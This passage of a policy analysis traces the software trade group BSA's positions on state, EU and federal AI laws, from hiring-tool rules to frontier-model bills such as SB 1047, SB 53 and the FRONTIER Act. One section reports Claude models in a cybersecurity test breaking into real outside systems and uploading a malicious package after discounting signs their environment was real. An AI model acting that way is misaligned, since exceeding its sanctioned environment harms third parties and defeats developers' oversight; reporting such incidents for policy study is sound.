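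The Record obtained that model bill and reported in early 2024 that bills in six states closely resembled it. The model bill's most disputed line limited the rules to tools designed to be "the controlling factor" in a decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because a company can say that its staff have the final word. The model bill also relied on companies' own impact assessments rather than independent audits, an approach BSA also favors.

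Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person stays in charge and accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool". The company also said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, two of the six states. Connecticut's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, confirmed he had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its proposed bill. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release on her bill quoted a Workday executive who was pleased to have "contributed to its development".

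A later comparison of the texts supports most of this reporting. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared 1,804 state and federal bills with Workday's model. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. Three bills from 2023 met that test, five from 2024 and one from the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the decline.

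Neither Connecticut's bill nor Colorado's met the threshold. Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, so amendments may have removed matching text. Even a few copied sentences can matter a great deal if they define what the law covers. The evidence shows that one BSA member supplied language to legislators and that BSA had a seat in Connecticut, but not that BSA wrote either state's bill.

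Virginia nearly followed Colorado in 2025 with HB 2094, a similar bill on high-risk AI. BSA wrote to legislators about it in January and again in February, before the governor vetoed it. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that loose definitions in the Virginia and Colorado bills could cover companies using decades-old software. BSA made the same criticism of Colorado's amendment in August 2025.

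### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also separates the two roles but puts more of the work on the developer, which it calls the "provider". The provider of a hiring tool has to manage the tool's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The provider also assesses its own compliance before sale, without an outside auditor. The employer using the tool has to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs and tell workers and applicants about it. A private employer generally doesn't have to write an impact assessment under the Act, whereas BSA's model would require one.

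The Act differs most from BSA's model after the sale. Providers must collect information on how their systems perform in use, and deployers must tell them about risks and serious incidents. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities. The EU thus requires the continuing relationship that BSA said Colorado shouldn't assume. The developer of the hiring tool could then notice a pattern that no single employer could see. The Act also addresses retraining, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

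These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. BSA joined other industry groups in a call on the AI part of the package in April 2026, and later described the agreement that EU negotiators reached in May as inadequate. A delay would give a company that sells hiring software more time to prepare, but it would not move any of the provider's duties to the employer.

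## Frontier model laws and federal preemption

The EU AI Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. Laws on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending apply when, for example, a bank relies on AI to decide on a loan. Frontier model laws instead apply to the company that trains the model, often before the model has any customers.

BSA prefers laws that regulate how AI is used. In an April letter on California's SB 1047, BSA (2024) argued that a frontier model might help run critical infrastructure or just suggest recipes, and that these uses carry different risks. It asked legislators to rewrite the bill around high-risk uses. But Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was worried about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack. An impact assessment at a bank would not address either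 danger, so BSA was in effect asking for a different bill. OpenAI and Cohere were not yet on BSA's list of members, so their joining probably doesn't explain its opposition, although Microsoft was already listed.

### BSA's objections to SB 1047

BSA commented on SB 1047 in detail in a letter of 11 June 2024. By then, the bill's threshold included training cost as well as computing power. BSA complained that the bill's requirements went far beyond those of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. BSA called that threshold "similar" to SB 1047's 10^26, but it is one-tenth as high.

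A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU's presumption would apply to it, but SB 1047 would not. BSA had a stronger case on what the two laws require. The EU requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, document serious incidents and keep the models secure. SB 1047 added duties that applied before training began, a requirement to be able to shut the model down, and a yearly certificate.

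A developer could avoid most of these duties through a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, it had to determine before training that the model would not come close to having a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to create a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage in a cyberattack. It also had to allow for changes others might later make to the model. BSA doubted that any model could qualify, and this seems right. Before training, a developer can only extrapolate from earlier models, which is hardest when the new model is larger than all of them. A developer without the exemption could still build the model if it followed the safety rules.

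Several of the bill's duties extended to derivative models, which other people make by modifying the original. BSA argued that the risk of a derivative depends on where a deployer uses it and with what safeguards, and that the bill therefore held developers responsible for "downstream uses over which they have no control". This is a good argument when a hospital adapts a model to schedule appointments, but a poor one when a terrorist downloads a model and strips out its safeguards. The terrorist is then the deployer with whom BSA wanted the developer to share responsibility. The dangerous ability may come from the original training, and the developer is the only company that can test for it before release.

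The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives. BSA welcomed an amendment that made allowance for open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The change made the requirement feasible but weakened it for the models that would be hardest to contain.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. BSA rightly criticised the definition of an incident for covering any unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), even if an employee got in through a clerical error and changed nothing. BSA's complaint about the deadline was less convincing, since a company can file a short report and add to it when it knows more.

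The reports would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology, which mostly handles the state government's own technology and has little experience regulating companies. A senior executive would also have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury and explain how the company's safety plan might fall short. BSA thought criminal penalties were disproportionate when the bill's terms were so vague, and warned that describing a plan's weaknesses could show attackers what to exploit. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest executive had less to fear than BSA implied.

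### The amendments and the veto

Legislators addressed some of these objections in August 2024. They dropped the Frontier Model Division but gave part of its work to a board in another agency, and they replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties. They also changed the standard developers had to meet in preventing severe harm from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The final bill had no limited duty exemption. It kept the computing threshold, the shutdown duty, the 72-hour deadline and some responsibility for derivatives.

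On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and more than a dozen other business groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, describing the changes to the bill as tinkering "at the edges". BSA did not sign their letter and was not part of a second veto request, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. On 17 September, BSA (2024) repeated that the bill was "complex and unworkable" and would blur the roles of different companies, but it did not ask for a veto and thanked Newsom for his "careful consideration".

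Supporters thought the bill required fairly little. The leading developers had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and a law would stop them from dropping the promise when a competitor got ahead. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, and Anthropic said it was good on balance. So did Notion, a maker of note-taking software that later joined BSA. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), misreadings of the text caused part of the opposition and influenced the final amendments.

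Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September after the technology industry ran what Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) called an "intense lobbying campaign". According to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), he objected that the bill judged models only by their cost and size, not their function. BSA had made much the same objection. Size is a crude guide to danger, but developers know it before they build a model, when nobody can yet measure what the model does.

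### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a workable approach. In June 2025, they reported growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical and biological weapons and that developers could lose control of the models. Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which was much less demanding than SB 1047. It dropped the shutdown duty and the certificate under penalty of perjury, and mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

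BSA still opposed the bill in August 2025, reusing several arguments from the year before, including those about recipes and the clerical error. It also warned that publishing detailed safety plans would create "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit", and called the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents unreasonable. BSA considered the definition of catastrophic risk too vague. The bill defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The dangerous capabilities it listed included the ability to "assist in" a cyberattack, which could describe almost any model that writes code.

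The law Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 addresses many of these complaints. It keeps that version's phrase "materially contribute" and its figures for deaths and damage. But it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts largely without human supervision, and it excludes harm from information that is already public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies can redact their published plans to protect trade secrets, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*. They must report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the clerical error no longer counts. Legislators removed the audits and raised the revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, but kept the 15-day deadline.

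BSA can't take credit for all of this, since many other groups wanted changes too. It also didn't win on the principle, because SB 53 applies to a model regardless of how anyone uses it.

BSA opposed a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. In May 2025, BSA and seven other organisations called the bill "premature" in a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), and compared it to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. They said the testing rules would fall hardest on young companies, and asked the state to target specific misuses of AI instead. BSA's own criticism in June was narrower. Heather Curry, its head of state advocacy, said in a BSA statement (2025) that the bill addressed "worthwhile considerations", but that its incident reporting rules were unworkable and that developers shouldn't have to publish their safety protocols.

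The bill was milder than the carmaker comparison suggests. The National Law Review noted that it didn't require a "kill switch", and it didn't hold companies liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model. New York enacted it in December 2025 and then amended it to match California's law more closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that, from January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. They may amend a report if they learn more later, which addresses much of BSA's earlier complaint about short deadlines.

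### Preempt With Precision

In January 2026, after almost two years of asking states not to regulate frontier models, BSA proposed a federal law on them. Craig Albright wrote in BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) that Congress could create "clear, mandatory obligations" for frontier models that pose certain risks. Developers would have to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it, requirements broadly similar to those in California and New York.

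In return, the federal law would displace state laws on the same issue, a principle BSA calls "Preempt With Precision". If Congress passed rules on frontier safety, California could no longer enforce its own, but Colorado could still regulate hiring software until Congress dealt with that too. This is narrower than a ban on all state AI laws. It would also give Congress a reason to write its own rules on an issue before removing the states' rules.

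Deciding what counts as the same issue is difficult. Illinois passed a frontier law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of large developers. If a federal law required safety frameworks but did not address audits, developers could argue that Congress had addressed frontier safety as a whole and so preempted Illinois's audit requirement. Albright also suggested "voluntary disclosure expectations", under which companies that chose to meet a federal standard would be exempt from mandatory state transparency rules.

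In 2024 BSA wanted California to "encourage" good practice at frontier developers, and now it accepted legal duties, which was a clear concession. But by January 2026, two large states had passed laws, so blocking regulation altogether was no longer realistic. BSA also remained wary of state bills. Three months later, Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, told Illinois senators that frontier safety involves national security and belongs in "a single, national law". She supported state duties only for high-risk uses. BSA probably accepted frontier rules in exchange for having a single set of them.

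According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), OpenAI wanted national standards, as did BSA, its trade association. Unlike BSA, it backed the Illinois bill in the meantime and said that the state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as essentially a national framework. This weakens BSA's warnings about a patchwork. The deadlines for reporting incidents vary, but a developer that reports everything within 72 hours will usually satisfy both California and New York. BSA has a better argument that weapons of mass destruction are a federal matter, though the lack of binding federal rules on the subject weakens it.

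In a July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA described the federal rules it would accept. It said the rules should cover only models that pass both a high computing threshold and a capability test, and should focus on expert-level help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Incident reporting should go to one national body and be limited to a narrow set of events, "such as" someone altering or stealing a model's weights. BSA also wanted the national framework to address both the development and the use of AI and to preempt "corresponding" state obligations. This position follows the January principle, but it could remove many more state laws because Congress would be addressing many more issues at once.

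### Models that broke out of their tests

Events that summer tested BSA's oldest argument against these laws, that a model's risk depends on how someone deploys it. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four incidents in which a Claude model taking a cybersecurity test broke into a real outside computer system. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, but concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

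No customer was involved in these tests, so a law on high-risk uses would not have applied. The developer was responsible, and SB 1047 and SB 53 both focus on developers. BSA could fairly answer that context still mattered, because the same models would have done no harm on a computer without an internet connection. But the context here was the developer's own laboratory, and BSA had argued for regulating the customer's context.

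The incident reporting that BSA prefers would probably not have covered any of the four cases, since nobody stole or altered the model weights. California's law may not require reports of them either, because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The version of SB 53 that BSA opposed also covered property damage. The capability test BSA proposes is a sensible addition to a computing threshold, but a developer has to run such a test to find out whether the law applies, and these accidents happened during testing.

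By then, BSA had largely conceded the point for one kind of model. In June 2026, BSA's *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* proposed giving trusted security professionals first access to the models most capable of hacking, so that they can fix vulnerabilities before the public gets access. In September, BSA (2026) turned this into a framework with criteria for choosing who gets priority. In it, BSA warns that such systems "create new risks if their capabilities become widely available" before defenders can use them. This warning treats a model's capabilities as a danger in themselves, before anyone has chosen a use for them. BSA still wants the arrangement to be voluntary, and Krishnamoorthy and Young (2026), in *AI, Sovereignty, and Security*, recommended the same approach to India in the autumn.

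### BSA and federal action

In 2023, Espinel told Congress, "Do not wait." That October, she also asked a House subcommittee for nationwide privacy rules (Espinel, 2023). By April 2025, she expected less from Congress. In *BSA CEO Victoria Espinel Warns Against Conflicting Federal AI Regulations*, Murph (2025) quotes her as saying that Congress should have a role but "is not where the action is", because it had so many other priorities. She worried about how many different sets of rules companies would end up with.

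The two remarks are compatible because the first was a request and the second a forecast. But the forecast makes BSA's conduct in 2025 harder to defend. BSA kept saying that a national law would be best, and over the next four months it opposed frontier bills in New York and California, the two states where legislators were about to act. If Espinel was right about Congress, defeating those bills would have left frontier developers subject to no American law of this kind.

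Presidents have filled part of the gap, but not very reliably. In 2023, President Biden ordered frontier developers to report certain information to the Commerce Department. BSA cited this order in June 2024 as a reason for California to hold back, but President Trump revoked it seven months later. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws and prepare a proposal for Congress. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, as Pillsbury (2026) reported. BSA responded in January by calling for federal legislation "grounded in areas of consensus".

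When the White House released its legislative framework in March 2026, Espinel welcomed its support for testing AI systems and for developers' access to training data. In her statement for BSA (2026), she added that passing a national law was Congress's job and that the law should leave room for "appropriate state-level flexibility". In June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that set up classified tests of frontier models and a period for the government to review them before release. Espinel praised its "voluntary and phased approach" in a statement from BSA (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the "significant institutional architecture" behind it. BSA had objected to California's pre-release checks in 2024, so it now seems to object mainly to compulsion and state control.

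Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

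Albright called the draft "credible and substantive" in a statement from BSA (2026). He said BSA would suggest changes to the definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. He did not include preemption, even though a ban on all state laws targeting model development could reach matters that the federal bill doesn't address, which BSA's own principle would have ruled out.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill includes audits, incident reports and what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) called a "uniform national standard". Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". The House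 referred the bill to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

By December, Trahan had revised it, and two other proposals were competing with it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

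BSA does not appear to have taken a public position on any of these latest versions. It would almost certainly oppose an approval requirement, because it has consistently asked for pre-release arrangements to be voluntary. The revised FRONTIER Act is a harder case for BSA, because it sets no binding federal safety standards but would let Illinois require audits and New York keep its 72-hour deadline.
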